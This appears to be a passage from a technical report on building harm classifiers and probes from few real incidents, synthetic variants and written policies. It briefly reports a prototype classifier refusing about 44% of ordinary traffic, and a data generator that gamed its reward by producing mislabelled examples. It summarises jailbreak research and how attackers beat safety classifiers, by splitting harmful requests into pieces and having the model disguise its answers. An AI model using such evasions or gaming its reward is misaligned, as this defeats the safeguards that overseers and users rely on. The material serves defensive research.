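A simple model explains why the AUC gain is largest for the smallest samples. Suppose a probe scores texts along the line from the average negative to the average positive, as the cosine-similarity probe roughly does. Each average is uncertain because it comes from a sample, and the uncertainties add up to

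v = 1/n₊ + 1/n₋,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With 5 of each, v is 0.4. Unlimited negatives reduce it to 0.2, which is what doubling both groups to 10 would have done. Negatives can never do more than that, because the uncertainty about the positives remains.

If texts vary equally in d independent directions and the two true averages are Δ standard deviations apart, the probe's AUC is approximately

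AUC = Φ( Δ² / √(2(Δ² + d·v)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take d = 50 and a signal strong enough for an AUC of 0.99 with unlimited data (Δ = 3.29). With 5 positives, unlimited negatives raise the AUC from about 0.92 to 0.95. With 100 positives they raise it by less than 0.002. The values of d and Δ are only illustrative, but the gains are similar to the measured ones.

The results on text messages suggest that the source of the harmless records used in training matters. A probe trained on 1,750 Enron emails may partly learn how spam differs from one company's correspondence, which is little use for text messages. A developer should probably collect harmless records from many kinds of traffic rather than more of one kind.

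Abundant negatives can also swamp the positives during training. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave each positive more weight when training the linear and sparse-autoencoder probes, so that positives and negatives counted equally overall. They report no such weighting for the attention probes, whose AUC was lower with the imbalanced data. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports a similar problem with fine-tuned classifiers. Plain fine-tuning worked poorly when only 3.6% of the training pairs were harmful, and the remedy was to raise that share to 20% by repeating harmful examples or dropping harmless ones.

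### Doubling the positives with a language model

Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried adding synthetic spam emails to sets of 1 to 10 real ones. They gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, all the spam they had so far and asked for new examples with a different structure, five at a time. They rejected batches that contained exact duplicates.

Adding one synthetic email for each real one raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points on average for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Average performance across all 13 probes was highest when the total number of emails was three times the original. It fell at 10 and 20 times, especially when there were very few real emails to start with. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn the language model's style. They also read the synthetic emails and found that some were very similar to each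 other.

Cosine-similarity probes got much worse with heavy expansion, perhaps because synthetic examples make up 95% of the "average positive" when the set is expanded to 20 times its original size. Sparse-autoencoder probes kept improving even at 20 times. On text messages, expanding the set to between three and five times its original size tended to help, but expanding it further did not help consistently.

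The developer in the running example has 21 positives for every real incident, a ratio in the range that made most probes worse. But the developer starts with 40 real incidents, so the damage may be smaller than it was with 1 to 10. The benefit may also be smaller. If a probe's ranking hardly improves between 50 and 150 real positives, going from 40 to 80 can't add much, even if the added positives are as good as real ones.

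### How good the scores are

These figures are all gains, and a probe could still be useless after a gain of 0.05. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report absolute scores for a related task, recognising conversations where a lot is at stake, such as medical emergencies. They first trained probes on synthetic conversations alone, then added labelled examples from the datasets they tested on, half of them positive. According to an online summary with the same title, the average AUC was 0.91 with no added examples, 0.94 with 32 and above 0.97 with 256. The first 32 examples, 16 of them positive, closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score, but the probes had already been trained on a large synthetic set.

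The best probe without the added examples had an AUC of 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations. The best prompted language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects users, and suggest using the probe to select conversations for a larger model to review.

Some concepts take more data. In a tutorial on fine-tuning its Gemma models, Google reports an AUC of 0.78 with 200 examples from ETHOS, a collection of online comments labelled for hate speech, and 0.88 with 800. The slower progress could be because people often disagree about what counts as hate speech, or because fine-tuning adjusts many more parameters than a linear probe does.

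### Google's 500 labels

In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) describe how Google's ad-safety team replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 expert ones. They used active learning, in which the current model helps choose the examples that people label next:

1. A prompted language model labels a huge pool of ads, for instance as clickbait or harmless.
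2. The team groups similar ads within each label and looks for places where a clickbait group overlaps with a harmless one.
3. In each overlap, it picks pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels and sends them to experts.
4. Half of the process is then training and half is checking: the team splits the expert labels at random, fine-tunes the model on one part and measures its agreement with the experts on the other.
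5. It repeats the process until agreement stops improving, which took five or six rounds.

Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the easier of two tasks, a 3.25-billion-parameter model reached a kappa of 0.36 with the crowdsourced labels and 0.56 with the expert ones. On the harder task, kappa rose from 0.23 to 0.38. Both models remained well short of the experts' agreement with each other, which was about 0.8. A smaller, 1.8-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing on either task.

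The number of positives fell by a factor of 28 to 50, which is less than the reduction in labels. About 5% of the crowdsourced labels were positive, or 5,000 examples, compared with about 40% of the expert labels, or roughly 100 to 180. (The 10,000 in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no scores.) Some of the improvement must also come from better labels, because the crowd's agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. The experiment had no group of randomly chosen ads with expert labels, so it can't separate the effect of choosing better ads from the effect of labelling them better.

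A developer with 40 incidents can't copy the method directly, because Google chose its 100 to 180 positives from a pool that could run to hundreds of billions of ads, while the developer has to take whatever incidents turn up. The developer can still use the same process to pick informative harmless records, which are plentiful, and to search stored traffic for unnoticed incidents. That search will only find incidents that the prompted model already flags as suspicious, or ones that resemble those.

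### Detection without training incidents

The prompted model in the first step of Google's process needs no training examples. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested this approach by asking general-purpose models whether a prompt was harmful and comparing them with five specialised products. The test used 990 plainly worded prompts and more than 5,000 disguised by simple encodings, fictional stories or another language model's rewording.

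| System | Plain harmful prompts caught | Disguised harmful prompts caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 87% | 87% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 79% | 90% | 6.2% |
| NeMo (a prompted GPT-3.5) | 86% | 80% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 67% | 78% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 5% | 55% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 80% | 0.0% |

(The original table appears to have its two detection columns swapped, since the paper's results by type of harm show LLM Guard catching almost no plain requests. The columns here follow those results.)

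The specialised products that did worst seem to have learned what a jailbreak looks like rather than what harm is. A general model's training data includes enough about bombs and fraud for it to recognise a request for help with them. The models tested date from 2023 to 2025, and current ones are much stronger. Even so, a false-positive rate of 1.5% is about 40 times the rate that made half the flags correct in the earlier self-harm example. Results for single types of harm are also imprecise. GPT-4 caught every request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the percentages imply about 30 such prompts, which is enough to support only a recall above 90%.

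OpenAI released the gpt-oss-safeguard models in October 2025. A developer gives the model a written policy and the text to classify, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends this approach for harms that are new or changing and for developers without enough samples to train a good classifier. The developer needs no incidents to start, although OpenAI used many expert judgements to train Safety Reasoner, the internal tool the approach is based on.

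OpenAI's hardest test applied several policies to each text and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores, since a model that is right 93% of the time on each of ten independent policies would score about 48%. Still, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of compute, so for biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall and then uses Safety Reasoner only on the messages they select.

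It can also be hard to set a threshold for a prompted model. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tried to set one for gpt-oss-safeguard that would flag 1% of harmless prompts. The model's scores were so close to 1 that the threshold had to be within a hundred-millionth of 1, and 17% to 25% of verdicts on harmful requests changed between runs, so Karne had to take a majority vote over three runs. A probe's scores are usually spread out enough to avoid this problem.

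A prompt still needs incidents for testing. *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (2024), an earlier Google project, labelled several hundred advertisers by hand and split them into three groups, two for improving the prompt and one for a final check. Developers can also include incidents in the prompt. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) retrieve labelled examples similar to the ad under review and show them to the model with the ad, which lets them act on a new kind of violation within days. Forty incidents could be used the same way, but an incident in the prompt can't also be a test case.

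### The harmless examples matter too

Karne's study also shows how much a classifier's recall can depend on its harmless examples. The study used 450 harmful requests from public benchmarks, which are synthetic records rather than real incidents. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, an open model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and reset the threshold after each training run to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The test used 105 other, indirectly worded harmful requests, all of which a current language model had answered.

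Before fine-tuning, Qwen3Guard's recall was 24%. Training on 450 harmful requests and 1,350 ordinary WildChat prompts raised it to 42%. Karne then added 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, a common way to reduce false alarms, and recall fell to 3.5%, with an interval of 0.6% to 7.2%. The added prompts were mostly indirect questions about sensitive subjects, all labelled safe, so the model apparently learned to classify indirect questions as safe.

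Harmless training examples can also hurt performance by raising the threshold. In an earlier version of the experiment, Karne took the harmless training prompts from OpenAssistant but still set the threshold on WildChat. Every threshold then rose above 0.99, and the model trained on the 450 original requests did worse than the model without fine-tuning. This is probably because the model had not been trained on prompts like WildChat's labelled as safe, so it gave some of them very high scores and the threshold had to be set above those scores.

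Changing only the sample used to set the threshold had a similar effect. Thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. Karne then set new thresholds to flag 1% of the LMSYS prompts and tested them on 344 harmful requests that the language model had refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded indirectly. A linear probe caught 74 of these at its old threshold and 18 at its new one. For Qwen3Guard without fine-tuning, the number fell from 99 to 14.

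A developer with 40 incidents can do little to get more positives but can choose all the harmless records. The ones used to set the threshold should come from the service's own recent traffic. The training data should include the same kind of traffic, and any difficult harmless examples need harmful counterparts in the same style.

### Why the formula asks for so many more

For a probe with 4,096 coefficients and 10% positives, the formula gave a minimum of 14,800 incidents, yet these experiments produced useful rankings with a few dozen or fewer. Most of the difference comes from the language model's earlier training. Its internal states may vary mainly along far fewer than 4,096 directions, and spam differs greatly from ordinary email along some of them.

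The simple model from earlier in this section shows how much this matters. The table assumes unlimited harmless records and gives approximate AUCs:

| Signal and number of directions | 1 incident | 10 incidents | 40 incidents | Unlimited incidents | Incidents needed to come within 0.01 of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signal, 50 directions | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | about 16 |
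| Strong signal, 4,096 directions | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.99 | about 1,340 |
| Weak signal, 50 directions | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.80 | about 400 |

Two findings suggest that better representations of the concept help. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam task on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positives, though not at every step. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that probes classified texts more accurately when the language model was first given a prompt about the task.

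Penalties allow a probe to use such a direction without fitting thousands of coefficients precisely. As the penalty grows, a linear probe with equally weighted groups approaches the difference between the two groups' averages, which can be computed with a single positive. A heavily penalized probe therefore has few effective parameters. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the penalty in advance for their main results, which also avoided the erratic tuning seen in the small medical samples.

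The gap is also partly because the experiments measured only ranking, while the formula's criterion is accurate probabilities. McKenzie and colleagues sent their probe's uncertain cases to a larger model. Because the probe's probabilities weren't well calibrated, they defined "uncertain" as close to the median score instead of close to 0.5. The probe was useful even though it would have failed the formula's criterion.

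The tasks were also easy, partly by design. Tyagi and Heimersheim wanted to test whether a probe can find what the model knows, so they kept only the test emails that Gemma-2-9b already classified correctly when given a few examples in the prompt. The prompted model would therefore score 100% on the same test without any training. McKenzie and colleagues similarly removed conversations whose stakes were ambiguous, but a classifier used on real traffic has to score many borderline cases.

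Finally, both teams tested on sets that were half positive, which hides the effect of a low base rate. At 43% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, 98% of flags are correct in such a test, but only 4% are correct when 1 in 1,000 cases is positive.

### When the harm is new

For a new kind of harm, the developer can't rely on pretrained features or an easy concept. A language model's training data includes many texts about spam and bomb-making, but the model may have no clear representation of an attack technique that appeared last month, or of a harm spread over many ordinary requests. With forty incidents, the probe would then fall in one of the lower two rows of the table. The penalty may also hurt the probe if the new harm shows up only in weak directions.

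Incidents of an older harm are a poor substitute for incidents of a new one, even when both have the same name. A standard deception probe trained on other data had an AUC of only 0.374 on one part of the MASK benchmark, according to *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026). In *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, probes averaged about 0.9 on the deception datasets they were trained on, but 0.468 on others.

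Badly calibrated probabilities are still tolerable for new harms, because the developer can rank conversations and set a threshold on harmless traffic. Precision at realistic base rates is also still low for these harms.

Before training anything, a developer can get some idea of which situation applies by having the language model classify the 40 incidents and a few thousand harmless prompts. If the model correctly flags most of the incidents at a low false-positive rate, a probe on it will probably need few positives. If it misses most of them, the formula's larger numbers are a safer guide, although a probe can sometimes find information that the model doesn't use in its answers. Synthetic records are also less likely to help in that case because, as Tyagi and Heimersheim point out, a model may have difficulty writing varied examples of something at the edge of its abilities. So the harms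 with the fewest real incidents may also be the ones that language models imitate worst.

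## Experiments that replace real incidents with synthetic ones

A language model can rewrite 40 incidents any number of times, but each variant repeats much of the original incident. Statisticians face a similar problem when they survey pupils from the same class or patients from the same clinic, and their formula for it gives a first estimate of how much information the variants add.

### The effective size of 840 records

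Classmates share a teacher and often a neighbourhood, so testing 25 pupils from one class reveals less about a country's pupils than testing 25 from different classes. The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures how alike the members of a group are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, so it is 0 if classmates are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a study of groups with m members each needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people as a study that samples individuals. Dividing the number of records n by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

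effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

In the running example, each incident and its 20 variants form a group of 21. If ρ is 0.8, the factor is 1 + 20 × 0.8 = 17. The 840 records then count as about 49 incidents, so the 800 variants add the equivalent of about nine.

Nobody has established that 0.8 is the right correlation for rewritten attacks. In practice, most correlations among people in the same group lie between 0 and 0.20, but 21 versions of one prompt are surely more alike than 21 classmates. A developer can estimate ρ by scoring all the records with a classifier that did not train on them. If the variance of the scores is 4 between incidents and 1 among the variants of one incident, then ρ is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The table gives the effective size of 40 incidents and their variants for several values of ρ.

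| Variants per incident | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 53 | 44 | 41 |
| 5 | 120 | 69 | 48 | 42 |
| 20 | 168 | 76 | 49 | 42 |
| 100 | 192 | 79 | 50 | 42 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 80 | 50 | 42 |

The ceiling is the number of incidents divided by ρ. When ρ is 0.8, five variants of each incident come within two of the ceiling, so the other 15 add almost nothing. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that measuring more than one member of a group has no advantage if the members are identical.

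This is a rough guide because the formula assumes that each group's members are a fair sample of the population. A clinic's patients are real, but a variant is a language model's guess at what another attacker might write. Telling the model to vary its wording more would lower ρ and raise the effective size, even if no attacker writes that way.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it counts incidents and leaves out what the language model learned from its own training data. A model trained on a lot of text about fraud and malware may write an attack in a language, or on a kind of target, that none of the 40 incidents involved.

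### Synthetic records from a biased source

Suppose a language model writes attacks from a description of the harm, without seeing any incidents. Each synthetic record is then independent of the 40 incidents, but the average synthetic attack differs somewhat from the average real one. Let b be this difference, in standard deviations, along each direction a probe uses. Writing more synthetic records gives a more precise estimate of their average but doesn't reduce b.

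The simple model from the previous section, in which a probe compares averages, shows what such records are worth. If a developer combines n real incidents with unlimited synthetic ones, using the best possible weights, the squared error of the estimated average is

1 / (n + 1/b²).

Unlimited synthetic records are therefore worth 1/b² real incidents. That is 100 incidents if b is 0.1, 25 if b is 0.2 and 4 if b is 0.5.

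The weighting can determine whether synthetic records help. With 40 incidents, 800 synthetic records and a b of 0.3, the best weighting counts each synthetic record 1/73 as much as a real one and gives the developer the equivalent of 51 real incidents. If the developer pools all 840 records equally, the synthetic ones dominate the average and the result is no better than 12 real incidents would give. Pooling helps only if b is below about 0.16. This would explain why Tyagi and Heimersheim got worse cosine-similarity probes when they expanded a few real spam emails 20-fold.

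Results from a related problem suggest that adding synthetic data to real data helps moderately. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) used synthetic data to help estimate regression coefficients on four text-analysis tasks, such as measuring politeness. Combining it with real data raised the effective sample size by slightly more than 50% at best, while synthetic data alone gave badly biased estimates. A 50% gain would make 40 real incidents as informative as 60.

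### Replacing human examples

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, measured how much worse a classifier performs when machine-written examples replace human ones. They used eight datasets, four for checking claims against a source text and four for answering questions about one. GPT-3.5 wrote new claims or questions, with their answers, from the source texts. Ashok and May then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures of human and synthetic examples, keeping the total number the same, and tested it on human examples.

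Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones reduced performance only slightly on almost all the datasets, but replacing the last 10% reduced it considerably. In a training set of 5,000 examples, having 125 human ones was reliably better than having none. The same pattern appeared with other languages, generators and fine-tuned models.

The biased-source model predicts this pattern. If unlimited synthetic records are worth 25 real ones, the first 125 real examples cut the squared error to a sixth of its initial value, and the next 125 cut the remaining error by less than half.

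Ashok and May also asked how many synthetic examples it would take to match 200 human ones. They trained on synthetic sets of increasing size and fitted a logarithmic curve to the results. They then added 200 human examples and used the curve to estimate the synthetic set size that would have performed equally well.

| Dataset | Task | Synthetic examples needed to match 200 human ones (mean) | Median |
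|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | Checking claims | 17,671 | 16,905 |
| ROPES | Answering questions | 17,333 | 6,006 |
| FairyTaleQA | Answering questions | 281,951 | 36,901 |
| FEVER | Checking claims | 1,155 | 237 |

On WANLI, one human example was worth about 88 synthetic ones. The FairyTaleQA mean is extrapolated far beyond the size of any dataset used for training, and the paper suggests reading it as a sign that human data may allow performance that synthetic data can't reach. On FEVER, performance levelled off early with either kind of data, so adding 200 human examples helped little.

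On the claim-checking datasets, the synthetic examples trained worse models than the human ones, but not because they lacked diversity. They contained fewer duplicates (5.5% versus 20.3% on FEVER) but stayed closer to the wording of the source text, which people tended to rephrase. A developer who checks only that synthetic variants differ from each other can therefore miss how they all differ from real attacks.

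These results may not apply to harm detection. The human examples in these datasets are mostly text that people wrote or revised on request, so they are also synthetic records by the definition used here. WANLI is an extreme case because GPT-3 drafted its examples and crowd workers revised and labelled them. Real attackers have their own aims and habits, and a language model may imitate them less well than it imitates a paid annotator. If so, real incidents are even more valuable than the table suggests.

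The comparison may also favour human data because the human training and test examples came from the same annotators. A model could learn habits of theirs that have nothing to do with the task. Ashok and May checked this by training on some claim-checking datasets and testing on another. Accuracy still fell as the synthetic share rose, so the annotators' habits can't fully explain the drop.

The usefulness of synthetic data also depends on the task. Zhuoyan Li and colleagues (2023), whom Ashok and May cite, found it less useful for subjective classification tasks. Whether a message is hateful or manipulative is more subjective than whether a text supports a claim. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared tasks in several languages. On sentiment, which is easy and common in pretraining data, models fine-tuned on synthetic examples could not beat the larger model that wrote them.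 Synthetic examples helped much more with sorting texts by topic or by the user's intent, especially in languages with little training data. When a large model already recognises a harm well, the main reason to train a small classifier on its output is to save compute.

In the running example, 40 of the 840 positives (4.8%) are real. Ashok and May found that a few human examples still made a clear difference at proportions in this range, but 40 is only about a third of the smallest number they found reliable at 5,000 examples.

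### Augmented patients

Medical researchers also generate synthetic patients, usually with models trained only on the small dataset being enlarged. Liu, El Kababji and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples*, tested whether this helps. They drew samples of 20 to 50,000 records from 13 large health datasets, enlarged each sample with four kinds of generator, trained boosted decision trees on the result and measured the AUC on held-out patients.

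Augmentation improved AUC for many small samples, in some cases by more than 0.1, but had little effect on large ones or lowered their AUC. The benefit disappeared at around 650 records for a simple set of insurance claims and at around 3,000 for a more complex set of drug side effects. No generator was consistently best.

Liu and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts whether augmentation will help a given dataset. The most important input was the AUC without augmentation, and a lower AUC made augmentation more likely to help. Small, balanced and complex datasets also benefited more. For 40 incidents, 360 harmless records and 10 parameters, their coefficients imply that augmentation is worth using only if the classifier's AUC without it is below about 0.82. Many safety classifiers are already above that. The regression is only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.77 on datasets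 not used to fit it.

They also applied the method to seven genuinely small datasets, of 92 to 700 patients. The AUC rose in all seven, by between 4% (from 0.71 to 0.75) and 43% (from 0.51 to 0.73). These gains are overstated, because the researchers tried four generators and amounts from 7 to a million records, then reported the combination with the highest AUC on the test folds. For comparison, they enlarged each dataset by duplicating real patients, but only to the size that had worked best for the generator. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to greater diversity, but in two of the seven datasets diversity did not increase by their own measure, even though the AUC rose by 0.06 and 0.11.

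A more likely explanation is that synthetic records smooth out accidental patterns in a small sample, much as a regularisation penalty does. Boosted trees overfit small samples badly, so they have a lot to gain from smoothing, probably more than a heavily penalised probe does.

### Balancing the classes

Variants also change the share of positives. Adding 800 of them to 40 incidents and 360 harmless records raises that share from 10% to 70% and multiplies the predicted odds of harm by about 21. van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured what such changes do to logistic regression. They compared uncorrected data with three ways of balancing it:

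- Undersampling discards non-events at random until the two groups are equal.
- Oversampling duplicates events at random.
- SMOTE creates new events at random points between an existing event and one of its nearest neighbours.

Of the three methods, SMOTE is the closest to rewriting an incident. In simulations where 1% of records were events, all three made the typical predicted odds at least 90 times too high. This is close to the factor of 99 implied by King and Zeng's correction, so a developer can correct the average prediction by adjusting the intercept.

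Adjusting the intercept doesn't correct the calibration slope, which was typically below 1 after SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, after oversampling, even with a ridge penalty. Each copy is probably counted as new evidence in the regression, the same mistake a developer would make by counting 840 events. None of the methods systematically raised the AUC, and undersampling often lowered it.

Developers often balance classes because a model trained on rare events seems to miss nearly all of them. In the paper's example, a model for diagnosing ovarian tumours caught only 31% of the malignant ones when it flagged predicted risks above 50%. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, raised this to about 70%, roughly the same as balancing did. The evidence is more mixed for other algorithms. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically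 Oriented Web Application* cites work in which resampling improved how well some machine learning models ranked cases but often left them overpredicting events.

A wrong intercept doesn't matter if a safety team sets its threshold on harmless traffic, but the team should still keep the variants from counting as independent evidence. One simple way is to give each of the 840 records a weight of 1/17, so together they count as 49.

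SMOTE can only mix events already in the dataset, while a language model can also draw on what it learned in training. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments, gpt-4o-mini, which was presumably trained on plenty of spam, wrote emails that helped their probes about as much as real ones.

### One example of each attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer could block a jailbreak technique after seeing it once. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a harmful request so that a language model answers it. They took six published techniques and one successful example of each. A language model summarised how each example worked, then wrote up to 1,000 variants that applied the same technique to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned an open safety classifier on the variants and ordinary chatbot prompts, and set its threshold to keep the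 refusal rate about the same as before.

The share of attacks that succeeded fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks using the same techniques, and by a factor of more than 15 for attacks using altered versions of those techniques. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

They also tested different numbers of variants. For the comparison without variants, they repeated the one real example until the training set was equally large. On average across both tests, 12% of attacks succeeded with repeated examples and only about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per technique, so the variety itself reduced successful attacks about ninefold. The choice of generator mattered less. Moving from the weakest to the strongest model they tried cut successful attacks by about 40%. Simpler defences gained less from variants. For a classifier built on text embeddings (numerical summaries of each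 prompt), 1,000 variants roughly halved the attack success rate.

With ρ at 0.8, six examples and 6,000 variants have an effective size of 7.5, so the clustering formula does not predict such an improvement. The improvement probably occurs because a jailbreak technique is close to a template that an attacker can apply to any harmful request. One example is enough to show the template, and a language model can easily supply the other requests, which the incidents lacked.

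The test was also favourable because the same software produced the training examples and the test attacks, so new attacks with the same technique closely followed the original pattern. The researchers designed the altered versions themselves, usually by adding a further disguise, but a human attacker who learns that a technique no longer works may switch to something quite different. The results also come from only six techniques, so they are weak evidence about other techniques, no matter how many attacks the researchers ran with each of the six.

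The factor of 240 is also imprecise. Each target model faced about 100 attacks per technique, or about 1,700 in all, so at most about seven can have succeeded after the defence. With so few successes, the true factor could easily be half or twice that.

Other kinds of misuse may have no template to copy. If 40 fraud attempts share little except their purpose, rewriting each one will mostly produce variations of those 40. Peng and colleagues add that responding after the fact works only if the developer notices the first attack quickly and can tolerate its success. They consider the approach inadequate on its own where a single harmful answer could cause great damage.

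### Training from written rules

For weapons of mass destruction, developers can't wait for a first incident. Anthropic's solution is to start from a written list of what is allowed and what isn't, which it calls a constitution. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they turned such a list into training data:

1. They wrote categories of harmful content, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and of harmless content, such as explaining school chemistry.
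2. A language model without safety training wrote requests in every category and answers to them.
3. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and wrapped them in known jailbreaks.
4. Another model invented further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
5. The team added harmless text from outside contractors, used no customer data for this pool, and fine-tuned one classifier for requests and one for answers.

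Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the classifiers reduced the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test on chemical weapons. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. Classifiers did better when trained on more data and on more kinds of paraphrase and disguise.

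So a classifier can work without any real incidents in its training set. It is harder to tell how well it works against real attackers. The automated test included 5,681 attacks built from techniques absent from the training data, but every attack in the test targeted one of the same ten questions. The reasoning behind the clustering formula applies here, so the results are much weaker evidence about other questions than they would be if each attack had targeted a different one.

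Sharma and colleagues also offered up to $15,000 to people who could get past an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten target questions. But that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no service could have used it. The low refusal rate was measured on a different classifier from the one these participants attacked. The team did test the improved method on a sample of the participants' prompts, with good results, but the participants had written them to defeat the prototype and had no chance to adapt.

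Further attacks by people exposed gaps that the synthetic data had left. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 695,000 queries to a system of the earlier type revealed 13 serious vulnerabilities. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question.

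The team's remedy was to let the classifier that read requests read the answers too, which needed no new kind of training data. Attackers then found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, about half the earlier rate of 0.019 per thousand. With only two vulnerabilities, the 95% interval runs from 0.001 to 0.032 per thousand queries, which includes the earlier rate, so the improvement could be due to chance.

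The final system adds a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, close to the false-positive rate at which half the flags were correct in the earlier self-harm example. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that worked fully on all eight target questions. This is useful evidence, but it can't be converted into an estimate of recall. Skilled attackers outside the reward programme had found such a method against an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic thus trained on synthetic data but used real conversations to measure false alarms and people to find the misses.

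### A million records from 46 policies

Astroware AI took the same approach with openly released models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) has 1,259,451 records, generated from 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers also generated harmless requests on the same topic, with the same vocabulary but a different purpose. This is meant to stop the classifier from flagging everything that mentions a weapon. Karne's harmless lookalikes, which sharply reduced recall, had no harmful counterparts in the same style.

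The developers note that freely generated prompts tend to be too clean and uniform, which makes a classifier look better than it is. They therefore had the generator imitate the style of real text collections.

On seven public benchmarks, the smaller model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on average and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90.9 out of 100, higher than the scores of open classifiers up to 30 times its size. The developers reviewed the apparent misses and concluded that most were labelling mistakes in the benchmarks.

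A false-positive rate of 4.3% is still far too high for a rare harm. At the self-harm base rate of 4 in 10,000, only about one flag in 120 would be correct. The false-positive rate would probably be lower in live traffic, which contains fewer borderline prompts than these benchmarks, but the benchmarks can't show how much lower.

The 1.26 million records average about 428 per subcategory. If records in the same subcategory are very similar, the breadth of the policies matters more than the number of records, and generating another million from the same subcategories would add little. The extra records would also add nothing about harms the policies don't cover.

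Adding harder examples can also make a classifier less accurate at its existing threshold. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on examples that were difficult for a small classifier, then fine-tuned the classifier on 10,000 new ones. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, average precision across all thresholds rose from 0.737 to 0.783, but F1 at the threshold in use fell from 0.686 to 0.572. The classifier ranked prompts better, but the old threshold no longer suited its scores, so the team would have needed to reset it using real prompts.

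When the generator was rewarded for examples the classifier got wrong, it learned to produce safe prompts labelled unsafe and unsafe ones labelled safe. A second round of this training reduced average precision to 0.694, below where it had started.

### From synthetic training to real conversations

Testing a classifier on text that no generator wrote is the most direct way to measure the value of synthetic training data. McKenzie and colleagues did this with their probes for high-stakes conversations. GPT-4o wrote the training set, and five of the six test sets came from people, including medical notes and mental-health posts. When they first asked GPT-4o for examples directly, its examples relied on a few telltale words. They then had it invent situations and write messages for each one in varied tones and languages. They also removed examples that could be classified from word counts alone.

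The probes described in the previous section ranked conversations well but missed more than half of the high-stakes ones at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding examples from the test datasets improved the probes.

Even then, a probe trained on both the synthetic data and the added examples did better than one trained on the added examples alone. The difference was very large with few added examples and shrank as their number grew, but it remained at 256. A developer with 40 incidents should therefore probably keep synthetic records in the training set, as long as they don't outweigh the incidents.

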